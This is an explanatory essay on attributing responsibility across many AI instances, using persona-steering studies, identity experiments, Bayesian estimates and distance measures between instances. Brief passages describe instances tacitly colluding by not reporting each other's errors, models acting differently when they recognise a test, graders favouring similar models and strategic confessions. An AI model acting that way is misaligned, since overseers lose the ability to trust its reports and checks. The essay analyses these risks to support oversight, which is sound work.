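Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the average internal activity for each. In Gemma 2 27B, that activity consists of more than 4,000 numbers, but four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters. Reaching 70% took eight dimensions in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important dimension ran from roles close to the usual helpful assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and demons.

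A long conversation about its own experience can push Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant's end of this scale, until it says it is conscious. Beckmann and Butlin kept the text of such a conversation unchanged but moved the vectors stored from the model's own turns about 15% along the scale. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the alteration and a "language model" every time with it. Two instances with identical transcripts can therefore present different characters, though in this case only because the researchers had altered one instance's stored vectors.

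From such results Beckmann and Butlin develop two further views. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the machinery in a running model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears. The views give these counts of minds (or of conversation partners, in Chalmers's case):

| View | The model changes midway | The persona changes midway | One model shows the same persona in two conversations |
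|---|---|---|---|
| Thread (Chalmers) | One | One | Two |
| Virtual instance | Two | One | Two |
| Instance-persona | Two | Two | Two |
| Model-persona | Two | Two | One |

Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between the last three. Against the instance-persona view, they note that a new persona keeps access to everything stored under the old one. People still regarded Phineas Gage, a railway worker, as the same man after an iron rod went through his brain and changed his character.

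The model-persona view would matter most for blame. If one mind were at work in all thousand conversations, the other 999 instances would share the culprit's mind, not just resemble it. The main objection is that no memory, belief or intention passes from one conversation to another, and Beckmann and Butlin admit that this is serious. The same lack of connection is why Ines was not to blame for the fire. The view also needs personas to have natural boundaries that show where the assistant stops and something else begins, and the evidence for such boundaries is still partial.

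The persona is a better unit in practice. If the thief had talked one instance into a reckless character, the firm could look for other instances in the same state and rewrite the system prompt to make that state harder to reach. With access to the network's internal activity, it could also keep the instances near the assistant's end of the scale. But the persona is a poor unit when the ordinary assistant made the payment, because nearly all the instances display the same polite, obliging character, including those that would have refused. Outward manner can also mislead. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant that is only playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the part does not.

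### The group

Two actions may also belong together because they contribute to one task. One instance reads the email, a second updates the supplier's record and a third sends the money. These instances may run on different models and share no conversation, connected only by messages or a shared file.

Training can also make instances act as a group. If a developer gives two instances half a maths problem each and rewards both only when the combined answer is right, training favours whatever makes them work well as a pair. Similarly, if one network plays the red, blue and green sides in a game and the developer rewards each side's moves by that side's score, training pushes the red moves towards helping red, even though the same weights also choose the blue ones. One could not tell from the weights alone who is working with whom.

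The firm can disband a group, block messages between its members or have one of them check with the supplier by telephone. These measures suit a failure that no member caused alone. The instance that sent the money may have relied on a record that looked correct, and the one that changed the record may have assumed that another would check it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats blame in such cases much like blame in any human organisation. An investigator may find a single culprit, but will more likely have to settle for a reasonable compromise, and the chain of responsibility may not end in one place.

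The group is the wrong unit for the firm's original thousand instances, because each works for a different client and has no contact with the others. They might all pay the thief, but they aren't a team that could be broken up. When instances do work as a team, holding the whole team to account can blame a member that did its part correctly or even raised the alarm.

### What a model says it is

One could ask the model which of these units it is. *The Artificial Self* describes two experiments from 2026 on how models answer.

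In the first experiment, 15 models from six companies each received a system prompt describing an identity. They were then told that this identity might be replaced and asked to rate seven possible replacements from −2 to +2. The labels were neutral and the order random, and each combination ran ten times. A description of the model as its weights scored +0.59 on average, and a rewording with the same meaning scored +0.58. A description of the model as a lasting character also scored +0.58, while a purely professional role scored −0.02. A description that contradicted itself, for example by saying that each instance was both fully the model and a completely separate entity, scored −1.72. The models evidently responded to the meaning of the descriptions, not just their style.

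The second experiment offered 13 models six coherent identities: the instance, the weights, the character, all running instances together, the family of successive versions, and the model with its tools and memory. When the system prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant with a certain name, 11 of the 13 rated the character highest, and it averaged 4.1 out of 5. But models that had been assigned one of the six usually kept it, making it their first choice 75% to 96% of the time, depending on the identity. Even the instance, generally the least popular choice under the neutral prompt, got 4.95 from models assigned it, against 4.96 for the character.

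There were exceptions, such as GPT-5.2, which never chose to remain the collection of all running instances after receiving that identity. Overall, the identity a model already held affected its ratings about as much as the appeal of the identity it was offered.

The firm could change its model's answer by adding a paragraph to the system prompt, but that would not change who paid the thief. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, and the experimenters suspect that some of the preferences come from that training.

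A model's account of its own past actions differs from a witness's memory because the model may not have taken those actions. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that any language model could receive another's conversation history and carry on as if it had been the one speaking. A model that had no part in paying an invoice could read the transcript and apologise for the payment. A confession may also be strategic. Arbel and colleagues note that a twin who is content if either she or her sister succeeds will happily confess to what her sister did.

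A model's conception of itself may still affect how well a penalty works. Arbel and colleagues observe that if all instances of a model share the same goals, ending one conversation is hardly a shutdown, because the other instances continue to pursue those goals. It therefore matters which unit a model's goals attach to, and the model's behaviour is better evidence of this than its description of itself. But even a sincere and accurate description would not settle which unit is responsible. A court can find an employee responsible for theft even if he honestly thinks of himself as only a part of his company.

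### Matching the cause to the response

The firm can choose the unit that contains the cause and that someone can act on, without deciding which of these units has a mind. If training made the model too trusting, the unit is the weights, and the developer should retrain them. If the firm's own instructions were careless, the unit is every instance under that system prompt. If the cause was a note in shared memory, the unit is every instance that reads the notes, and the firm should correct the notes before restarting any of those instances. If one client's inbox held an exceptionally good forgery, the unit may be just that conversation, unless the thief has written to other clients too.

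Sometimes nobody at the firm can act on the unit that contains the cause. The weights usually belong to another company, which may take months to retrain them. A persona may be identifiable only from internal activity that the developer does not let customers see. A group may include an instance that belongs to a supplier, and the conversation in which an instance made the payment may already be over. The firm should then act on whatever part it controls, for example by requiring a telephone call before any instance changes bank details, and report the cause to whoever can remove it. It should still record the real cause. If it attributes a fault in the weights to the system prompt because it could change only the prompt, someone may later delete the telephone rule as a leftover from old instructions, and the thousand instances will be as easy to fool as before.

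## When one instance's behaviour is evidence about another

Before the firm knows why one instance paid the thief, it has to estimate how likely the other 999 are to do the same. How much the payment should change that estimate depends on what the firm already knew about the model. If it had tested the model on thousands of forged emails, it would learn little from one more result, but if it had never tested the model, it might have to raise its estimate tenfold.

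### A known propensity

Suppose the firm somehow knew that the model pays in exactly 1% of runs when it receives this forged email in this context. One instance pays. Another instance with the same context still has a 1% chance of paying, because each instance makes its own random draws. In the same way, a die that has just come up six is no more likely to come up six on the next throw. If *p* is the propensity, then

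P(second pays | first pays, *p*) = *p*

Once you know *p*, neither outcome gives you any more information about the other, which statisticians call conditional independence. This no longer holds if the instances have contact, for example through shared notes.

The firm can learn about one instance from another's behaviour because in practice it doesn't know *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, although the tosses do not affect each other. Likewise, the payment is evidence about the model's propensity, and if the instances have no contact, it has no other bearing on what the next one will do.

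The firm might put the chance of payment at 1% while being unsure of the model's propensity to pay. It might think there is a 2% chance that training left the model gullible enough to pay half the time, and that otherwise the model never pays. If an instance pays, the firm knows that the model is gullible, and the next instance has a 50% chance of paying.

### How far one payment should raise the estimate

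Most real beliefs lie between these two cases. To describe them, it helps to ask whether the firm regards its instances as exchangeable, meaning that swapping one instance for another does not change the probability of any pattern of payments. For example, the firm would think instances 3 and 7 exactly as likely to be the two that pay as instances 12 and 40. This is reasonable if the firm knows nothing relevant that distinguishes the instances. If it learns that half of them have a different system prompt, it can no longer reasonably treat them all as exchangeable, but it could still treat the instances within each half that way.

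Exchangeable instances need not be independent. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if an exchangeable series of yes-or-no outcomes could continue forever, the outcomes can be treated as sharing a single unknown propensity and as independent once that propensity is fixed. This can fail for a short series. If a shared limit lets exactly one of two instances pay, and each is equally likely to be the one, the instances are exchangeable, but a payment by one shows that the other will not pay. Ordinary instances have no such limit, and the firm can always run more of them.

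A common way to describe uncertainty about a propensity is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are positive numbers and the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the firm then sees *k* payments in *n* runs, its new distribution is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and the chance that the next instance pays is

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

It is as though the firm had already seen *a* payments and *b* refusals before the first run. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model.

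If a firm's prior (the distribution it starts with) is Beta(0.1, 9.9), the mean is 0.1/10, or 1%. After one payment the distribution is Beta(1.1, 9.9), and the next instance has a 1.1/11, or 10%, chance of paying. A prior of Beta(1, 99) also has a mean of 1%, but one payment raises it only to 2/101, or about 2%.

| What the firm believed beforehand | Chance of payment before | Chance for the next instance after one payment |
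|---|---|---|
| The propensity is exactly 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 10% |
| One chance in fifty that the model pays half the time; otherwise it never pays | 1% | 50% |

The two beta priors assign different probabilities to a bad model. Beta(0.1, 9.9) puts most of its weight very near zero but leaves about a 6% chance that the model pays more than once in twenty runs. Under Beta(1, 99) that chance is only 0.6%. The firm might choose between them by looking at past faults in similar models. Beta(0.1, 9.9) fits better if most of those faults affected either a large share of runs or almost none, and Beta(1, 99) fits better if they were mostly rare accidents that could happen with any model.

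The rise also depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which researchers can measure. It is the share of total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. Here the groups are the different models that the firm thinks it might have, and ρ is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). If *m* is the mean propensity, the chance that the next instance pays after one payment is *m* + (1 − *m*)ρ. For Beta(0.1, 9.9), ρ is 1/11, which again gives 10%.

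### When the contexts differ

The other 999 instances work for other clients, so they have different contexts and perhaps different propensities. Let *p*₁ be the model's propensity to pay in the context where the theft happened and *p*₂ its propensity in another client's context. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the firm's mean estimates of *p*₁ and *p*₂.

1. If the firm knew both propensities, the two outcomes would be independent, so the chance that both instances pay would be *p*₁ × *p*₂.
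2. The firm does not know them, so it has to average *p*₁ × *p*₂ over all the values it thinks possible. That average is *m*₁*m*₂ + Cov(*p*₁, *p*₂), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two propensities rise and fall together.
3. Dividing by *m*₁, the chance that the first instance pays, gives the chance that the second pays given that the first did:

P(second pays | first pays) = *m*₂ + Cov(*p*₁, *p*₂) / *m*₁

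The covariance is taken over all the models the firm might have bought, weighted by how likely the firm thinks each one is. It is positive if the models that pay readily in one context also tend to pay readily in the other.

Suppose the firm's prior is Beta(0.1, 9.9) in both contexts. The standard deviation of each propensity is then 0.03. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.00045. Dividing by 0.01 gives 4.5%, so the second instance's chance of paying rises from 1% to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1 it would rise to 10%, as in the original context, and with a correlation of 0 it would stay at 1%. The correlation could also be negative, for example if training that made a model suspicious of casual emails also made it more trusting of formal ones.

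Two instances' propensities can be highly correlated even if the instances behave differently. Suppose another client's instructions cut the propensity to a tenth, so that *p*₂ is *p*₁/10 for every model the firm might have. The correlation is 1, and one payment still raises the estimate for that client's instance tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Conversely, a model might have the same 1% average propensity in two contexts for unrelated reasons, and then a payment in one would be no evidence about the other.

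So a distance that only compares average behaviour could mislead the firm in either direction. A distance helps the firm predict the next theft, and decide which instances to worry about, only to the extent that the correlation between propensities falls predictably as the distance grows. To use invented numbers, if contexts at a distance of 0.2 had a correlation of 0.8, and contexts at a distance of 0.6 had a correlation of 0.3, the firm could convert those distances into chances of another theft of 8.2% and 3.7%.

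Smolin and Wilder found that one instance's behaviour is weaker evidence about another's when the two have reasoned separately. Their statistical model, like the one above, treats a language model's answers as independent once a hidden degree of belief is fixed. They had two models reason about each case five separate times and asked further questions after each stretch of reasoning. Answers that followed one stretch usually helped predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same stretch generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better. The weights and the original question were the same throughout, so the difference came from the reasoning the model had written.

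### What good behaviour shows

One refusal changes the firm's estimate much less than one payment does. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), a refusal lowers the estimate only from 1% to 0.91%. After a single payment, the firm would need to see 99 refusals to bring the estimate back to 1%. That number is *b*/*a*, so it is the same under Beta(1, 99).

If the firm has seen no payments, it can estimate an upper bound on the propensity without a prior. If the propensity is *p*, the chance of seeing no payments in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So after *n* runs with no payments, the firm can take 3/*n* as an approximate upper bound, with 95% confidence. After 300 such runs, the bound is 1%. A model with a 1% propensity would still pay about ten times if a thief sent it a thousand such emails.

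Earlier tests also change how much a payment raises the firm's estimate. If the firm began with Beta(0.1, 9.9) and then saw 300 refusals, its estimate would be about 0.03%. One payment after that would raise it to 0.35% rather than 10%. The firm would still have reason to investigate, but less reason to stop everything.

These calculations count only runs in which something could have gone wrong. If the 999 instances have spent a year paying ordinary invoices, their good conduct shows very little about how they treat forgeries. If the firm tries ten forged emails thirty times each, it learns a good deal about how the model responds to those ten, but it does not have 300 independent checks on forged emails in general. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, tests and real work are different contexts, and the correlation between its behaviour in each may be low.

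### An instance that considers its copies

An instance deciding whether to trust an email and pay can view its own choice as the firm views the payment, as evidence that other instances in similar contexts will do the same. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should take such evidence into account when choosing. Most of the argument concerns Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969.

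A person faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor has already studied her, and it put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about her winnings, which, if the predictor is reliable, is taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, which is taking both, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the second box leaves her $1,000 better off either way.

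David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is really the same problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but they both do better if neither is selfish. In Lewis's version, each may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves it. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, sets out his reasoning before disputing it:

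1. In Newcomb's problem, I get my million if and only if the predictor predicts that I will leave my thousand.
2. It does not matter when the prediction happens, or even whether anyone makes it. It is enough that my million depends on the result of some process that could predict my choice.
3. A replica of me, facing the same choice, would be such a process.
4. Another person in a similar situation can serve as the replica, so the other prisoner will do.

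The replica can be a poor one. Let *r* be the probability that it makes the same choice as I do, whichever I choose. If I leave the thousand, my expected winnings are *r* × $1,000,000. If I take it, they are $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000. Leaving it has the higher expected value if *r* is above 0.5005. Lewis concluded that the two theories already disagree when the agent thinks the replica will do "little better than chance".

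The threshold is so low because the million is much larger than the thousand. If leaving the smaller sum gives the other person only *G* times as much, *r* must exceed ½ + 1/(2*G*), which is two thirds when *G* is 3. How alike two instances must be for evidential decision theory to recommend cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs, so no single distance could mark the boundary for every decision.

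Lewis thought that a rational person would take the thousand. Causal decision theorists hold that a good decision aims at good outcomes, not at signs of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies their view to two "psychological twins", who think alike and know it but cannot communicate. If one twin cooperates, she has excellent evidence that the other will too, but she doesn't make the other cooperate, any more than one coin toss landing heads makes the next land heads. She is better off acting selfishly whatever the other twin does.

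The usual objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can add that it would be rational to become the sort of person who takes one box before the predictor decides whether to put the million in. Taking one box when the time came would still be irrational. An AI developer could do this preparation through training, which causally affects every instance. A causal decision theorist could therefore recommend training instances to cooperate with their copies, while insisting that each trained instance would do better by defecting.

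In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends the causal view with predictors that could actually exist. Such a predictor could sort people into categories by biography and crude brain measurements, then predict that each person will do what most of her category does. Neal describes a participant's beliefs with beta distributions, as above. If her prior for how often her category takes one box is Beta(*a*, *b*), taking one box herself updates it to Beta(*a* + 1, *b*), much as a payment by one instance changes the firm's estimate for the rest.

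A participant's choice is weaker evidence about the prediction if she knows she is unusual. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall. One participant knows she belongs to a fifth of the population that differs from the rest in some way the predictor does not use, so she should put its accuracy in her own case at only about 56%. Similarly, its own choice gives an instance with an unusual context weaker evidence about instances elsewhere. But 56% is still above the 50.05% threshold, so evidential decision theory would recommend the same choice when a million dollars is at stake.

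Neal thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant could not then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice might determine whether the million goes into the box, so causal decision theory also recommends taking one box. An AI instance has more reason than a person to consider this possibility, because a developer can run the same weights and context as a test before using them for real.

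Woodward objects to Lewis that real-life prisoner's dilemmas, such as trade disputes between nations, usually recur between the same parties. In repeated play, leaving the thousand every time pays better even if the predictor is only a little better than chance, so conclusions about a single choice may not apply to repeated ones. This objection is weaker for instances that meet once and remember nothing afterwards. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged Lewis's argument on other grounds, and Céspedes (2013) defends it in *There are replicas and replicas*.

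### Agents that know how alike they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) avoids much of this dispute by looking at the people who design the agents. Two principals each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each program receives a single number measuring how differently the two programs make this particular decision.

In the simplest example, an agent can either take 1 point for itself or cooperate by giving the other agent 3. Each principal picks a threshold for its agent. The agent then sees a number, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates only if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so both agents always cooperate and each scores 3.

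Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to ¾ to gain points. Its agent now sees a gap of ¼ plus noise and takes the point half the time, which gains 0.5 points on average. But the other agent also sees a gap and now cooperates only three quarters of the time, so the first principal loses 0.75 points on average and ends up with 2.75 instead of 3. No other change of threshold would raise its score either, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither principal can gain by changing its own program alone. A causal decision theorist can accept this result, because lowering the threshold changes what the other agent sees.

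The possible outcomes depend on how the number measures the difference between the players. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, any outcome is possible in equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. If the number is always the same, it gives the players no information, and both defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

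They also trained neural networks on a more complicated version of the game. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. The average score was −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and full defection gives −5. Without that preparation, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. Even the prepared networks cooperated less as they continued training against each other.

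Language models often respond to a stated similarity score without any special training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that they were playing a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a similarity score between 0% and 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and less often at higher scores.

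Models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, which is the *r* in Lewis's problem, but many did not check whether this was justified. When the prompt said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. A meaningless distance can therefore change how instances behave as well as mislead observers.

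Knowing that the other player is a copy helps only in some tasks. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of a model can partly exploit this knowledge in games that reward both for making the same choice. The knowledge can hurt in games where they need to make different choices, because both copies reason alike and have no basis for deciding which of them should take which role.

Instances that reason about their copies could also coordinate without communicating. Suppose two of the firm's instances check each other's payments, and each does not report the other's mistakes because it expects the other not to report its own. An investigator who found no messages between them could not conclude that they had acted independently, and blocking messages between them would not prevent this.

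## Choosing a measure of distance between instances

A distance is useful to the firm only if instances that are close together tend to share the weakness that let the thief in. Instances that are close on one measure are often not close on another. Some measures compare how the firm set the instances up. Others compare what the instances write, which cases they get wrong, or what happens inside the network, and others test how well one instance's record predicts another's behaviour.

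Suppose two instances, A and B, work for different clients, and the firm runs each of them many times on the same forged email. A refuses to pay in 90% of runs and asks a supervisor in the other 10%. B refuses in 88%, asks in 10% and pays in 2%.

### Differences in set-up

The simplest measure compares five components of two instances (the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the history) and takes the fraction that differ. If A and B differ only in system prompt and history, the distance between them is 2/5, or 0.4. The firm can calculate this from its own records without running the model. If no component differs, the two instances have the same propensities.

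A count of changed words treats all differences as equally important. Deleting "not" from "do not change bank details because of an email" changes one word of a 400-word prompt, and translating the prompt into French changes all 400, but the deletion is much more likely to let a fraud succeed.

Another company may keep its instances' set-up secret, but *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) identifies set-ups from outputs alone. It asks a model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at being random, and their patterns depend on their weights, prompt and sampling settings. From 32 sequences, the method picked the right set-up out of 237 about 77% of the time. It rarely confused two base models. It had most difficulty with set-ups of one model that differed in system prompt or in quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision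 to save money. It also recognised only 41% of the set-ups missing from its database as unknown.

The firm can use such a fingerprint to detect that a supplier has changed something, but not to judge whether the change matters, since a new prompt might alter the sequences of "car" and "sun" without affecting payments.

### Distances between output distributions

The firm can instead compare how likely the two instances are to produce each outcome. Let P(*x*) and Q(*x*) be the probabilities that A and B, respectively, give to outcome *x*.

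| Measure | Definition | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Half the sum, over all outcomes, of the gap between P(*x*) and Q(*x*) | 0.02 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from A to B | Σ P(*x*) ln[P(*x*)/Q(*x*)] | 0.020 nats |
| KL divergence from B to A | Σ Q(*x*) ln[Q(*x*)/P(*x*)] | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average of the KL divergences from A and from B to the midpoint (P + Q)/2 | 0.007 nats |
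| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), squared, comparing actions | Σ [P(*x*) − Q(*x*)]² | 0.0008 |

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two instances assign to the same event. Here it is 2 percentage points, for payment and for refusal.

KL divergence from A to B measures how strongly, on average, an outcome produced by A points to A rather than B. Its unit here is the nat, and one nat corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. The divergence depends on the direction. It is infinite from B to A because A never pays, so a single payment would prove the instance was not A. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each instance with a mixture of the two, and it is at most 0.69 nats.

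Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two outputs are. The squared MMD between instances A and B is the average similarity of two outputs from A, plus the average similarity of two outputs from B, minus twice the average similarity of one output from each. If the kernel gives 1 for the same action and 0 for different actions, the average similarity is the share of pairs that match. This share is 82% for two runs of A, 78.48% for two runs of B, and 80.2% for one run of each, so the squared MMD is 0.82 + 0.7848 − 2 × 0.802, or 0.0008.

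These measures require different kinds of access. Estimating KL divergence between long texts usually requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. MMD requires only samples of output. The firm can also estimate total variation from samples, but only after sorting the outputs into a few categories. Without categories, each distinct text would count as a separate outcome, so two batches of long replies from a single instance might have no text in common, and the estimated distance would be 1, the maximum.

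### Why a small distance cannot rule out rare conduct

A total variation of 0.02 is reassuring for common behaviour. If one instance refuses 90% of the time, the other must refuse at least 88% of the time. But the same distance allows one instance never to pay while the other pays in 2% of runs, as with A and B. If a thief sent B a thousand such emails asking for $40,000 each, the firm would lose about $800,000.

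Averaging over contexts makes this worse. Suppose the firm measures total variation on a hundred kinds of email and gets an average of 0.01. The instances may differ by 0.01 on every kind, or they may behave identically on 99 kinds and completely differently on the last. If the last kind is the forged invoice, the average is almost useless.

A distance between whole distributions therefore gives no assurance about any event rarer than the distance itself, so the firm has to count the payments. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs about 150 runs to be fairly sure of seeing a payment if B pays in 2% of runs, and about 3,000 if B pays in 0.1%. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models, and these researchers also regarded rare outliers as disproportionately important for safety.

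### How small differences build up

An instance may generate thousands of tokens before it pays an invoice. KL divergence is convenient for comparing such long runs because the divergence between two whole runs is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that the first instance produces. So if instances A and B differ by 0.001 nats at each step, they differ by 1 nat after 1,000 steps.

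For scale, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 52.2% of the time differ by about 0.001 nats per toss. Someone guessing which of the two coins was tossed will be right about 51% of the time after seeing one toss and about 76% of the time after seeing a thousand, which corresponds to a total variation of 0.52.

The firm can set an upper bound on the difference without knowing how it arises. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For a divergence of 1 nat the bound is 0.71, so instances that are almost indistinguishable at each step could still differ by up to 71 percentage points in how often they end by paying. The actual difference may be much smaller. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the inequality is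 loose when the difference is concentrated on a few tokens.

The average over steps can also hide which steps differ. A thousand steps that differ by 0.001 nats each give the same average as 999 identical steps and one that differs by 1 nat. In the second case, the firm should examine that one step, since it may be where the instance decides whether to trust the email.

### Different words and the same decision

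Two instances may write very differently and make the same decision, or write almost the same thing and decide differently. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) shows that KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL of whole outputs = KL of the actions + average KL of the wording, given the action

Suppose A answers in English and pays 1% of the time, while another instance, C, usually answers in French but pays exactly as often. The wording part of the divergence from A to C might be 40 nats, and the action part would be zero. A fourth instance, D, words everything as A does until the final tool call, but pays half the time. From A to D, the wording part would be zero and the action part 0.64 nats. Total divergence would therefore place D far closer to A than C is, even though D would ruin the client and C would behave like A.

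The kernel in MMD raises the same problem. A kernel that counts matching tokens position by position would score two 50-token replies as nearly identical if they differed only in whether they said "approve" or "reject". *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an agent's choice of tool and ignores the wording. For the firm, the relevant choice is between the tool for paying and the tool for asking a supervisor.

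Another common approach uses a separate model to turn each reply into a vector, called an embedding, and measures how far apart the vectors are. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, did this for 32 models on 10,000 prompts. For 21 of them, the nearest neighbour came from the same family. Embeddings evidently reflect something about how models write, but they also reflect the subject. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a study that treated a similarity of 0.8 as a sign that models were converging on the same ideas. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs passed that threshold even when the two replies expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Two replies about a forged invoice may likewise be similar mainly because both are about the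 invoice, even if one instance pays it and the other doesn't.

### Agreement beyond chance

None of the figures so far show whether two instances fail on the same emails. Suppose two instances each make the payment requested in 10 of 1,000 forged emails. Their payment rates are identical whether they were fooled by the same ten emails or by ten different ones. Even if all ten were different, the instances would agree on 980 emails, or 98%, because both are nearly always right.

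Error consistency, a measure from research on image classifiers, corrects for this. Let *c*_obs be the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong, and let *c*_exp be the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Then

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

When each instance makes errors on 1% of emails, *c*_exp is 0.99² + 0.01², or 0.9802. *k* is 1 if the instances paid the same ten emails and about −0.01 if they paid different ones. In the second case, their 98% agreement is no more than chance would give.

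*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends error consistency to multiple-choice questions. Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ, and it ignores how confident each model was. The paper's measure, CAPA, keeps the formula but redefines observed and expected agreement. Observed agreement becomes the probability that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other. Expected agreement assumes that each model gives the right option its usual probability and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones.

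For example, suppose two models each assign a probability of 0.7 to the right option on every four-option question and put the remaining 0.3 on the same wrong option. Observed agreement is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52, so CAPA is 0.06/0.48, or 0.125. If they put the 0.3 on different wrong options, observed agreement falls to 0.49 and CAPA to −0.06.

The two models in the first case are identical but score only 0.125. CAPA measures whether two draws match, and two draws from the same uncertain model often don't. A low score may therefore reflect the models' uncertainty rather than a difference between them.

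Goel and colleagues used the measure to study models that grade other models' answers. All nine they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. They also found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more. If the firm has one instance check another's payments, shared errors matter more than similar style, because a checker that makes the same mistakes would approve the same forgeries.

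These measures require test cases with known correct answers, and CAPA works best with the model's probabilities. The measures also fail when mistakes are too rare to appear in the test. If neither instance pays a forgery, expected agreement is 100% and error consistency becomes zero divided by zero.

Case-by-case agreement and similarity of distributions can move in opposite directions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) reports a comparison in which a more formal prompt improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents by 0.062 but moved its overall distribution of answers 0.047 further from theirs.

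### Distances inside the network

If the firm has access to the network's internal activity, it can give two instances the same text and measure the distance between their vectors at each token. In a toy case, the activity consists of two numbers. The first is the natural logarithm of the odds of paying, and the second has no effect on payment. Instances at (−4.6, 1) and (−4.6, 5) are 4 apart, but both pay 1% of the time. An instance at (−2.2, 1) is only 2.4 from the first instance but pays 10% of the time. The ordinary distance ranks the two pairs the wrong way round because it gives the second number as much weight as the first.

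A better measure weights each direction by its effect on the output. If δ is a small difference between two instances' activity at the last layer, the KL divergence between their next-token predictions is approximately ½δᵀ*F*δ. The matrix *F*, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the prediction is to a change in each direction. Doubling a small difference therefore makes the divergence about four times as large, unless the difference lies in a direction that doesn't affect the output.

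In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open models the same text marked either as the model's own message or as someone else's. Models that differed more internally between the two versions also tended to differ more in their next-token predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Whether the difference affected an answer depended on the question. When asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8-27B named itself with a probability of 0.77 if the message was marked as its own, and at most 0.07 if it was marked as someone else's. But when the researchers asked the models they studied most closely for the last number in the message, or for the answer to an unrelated multiplication problem, at least 93% of the answers were right under either marking.

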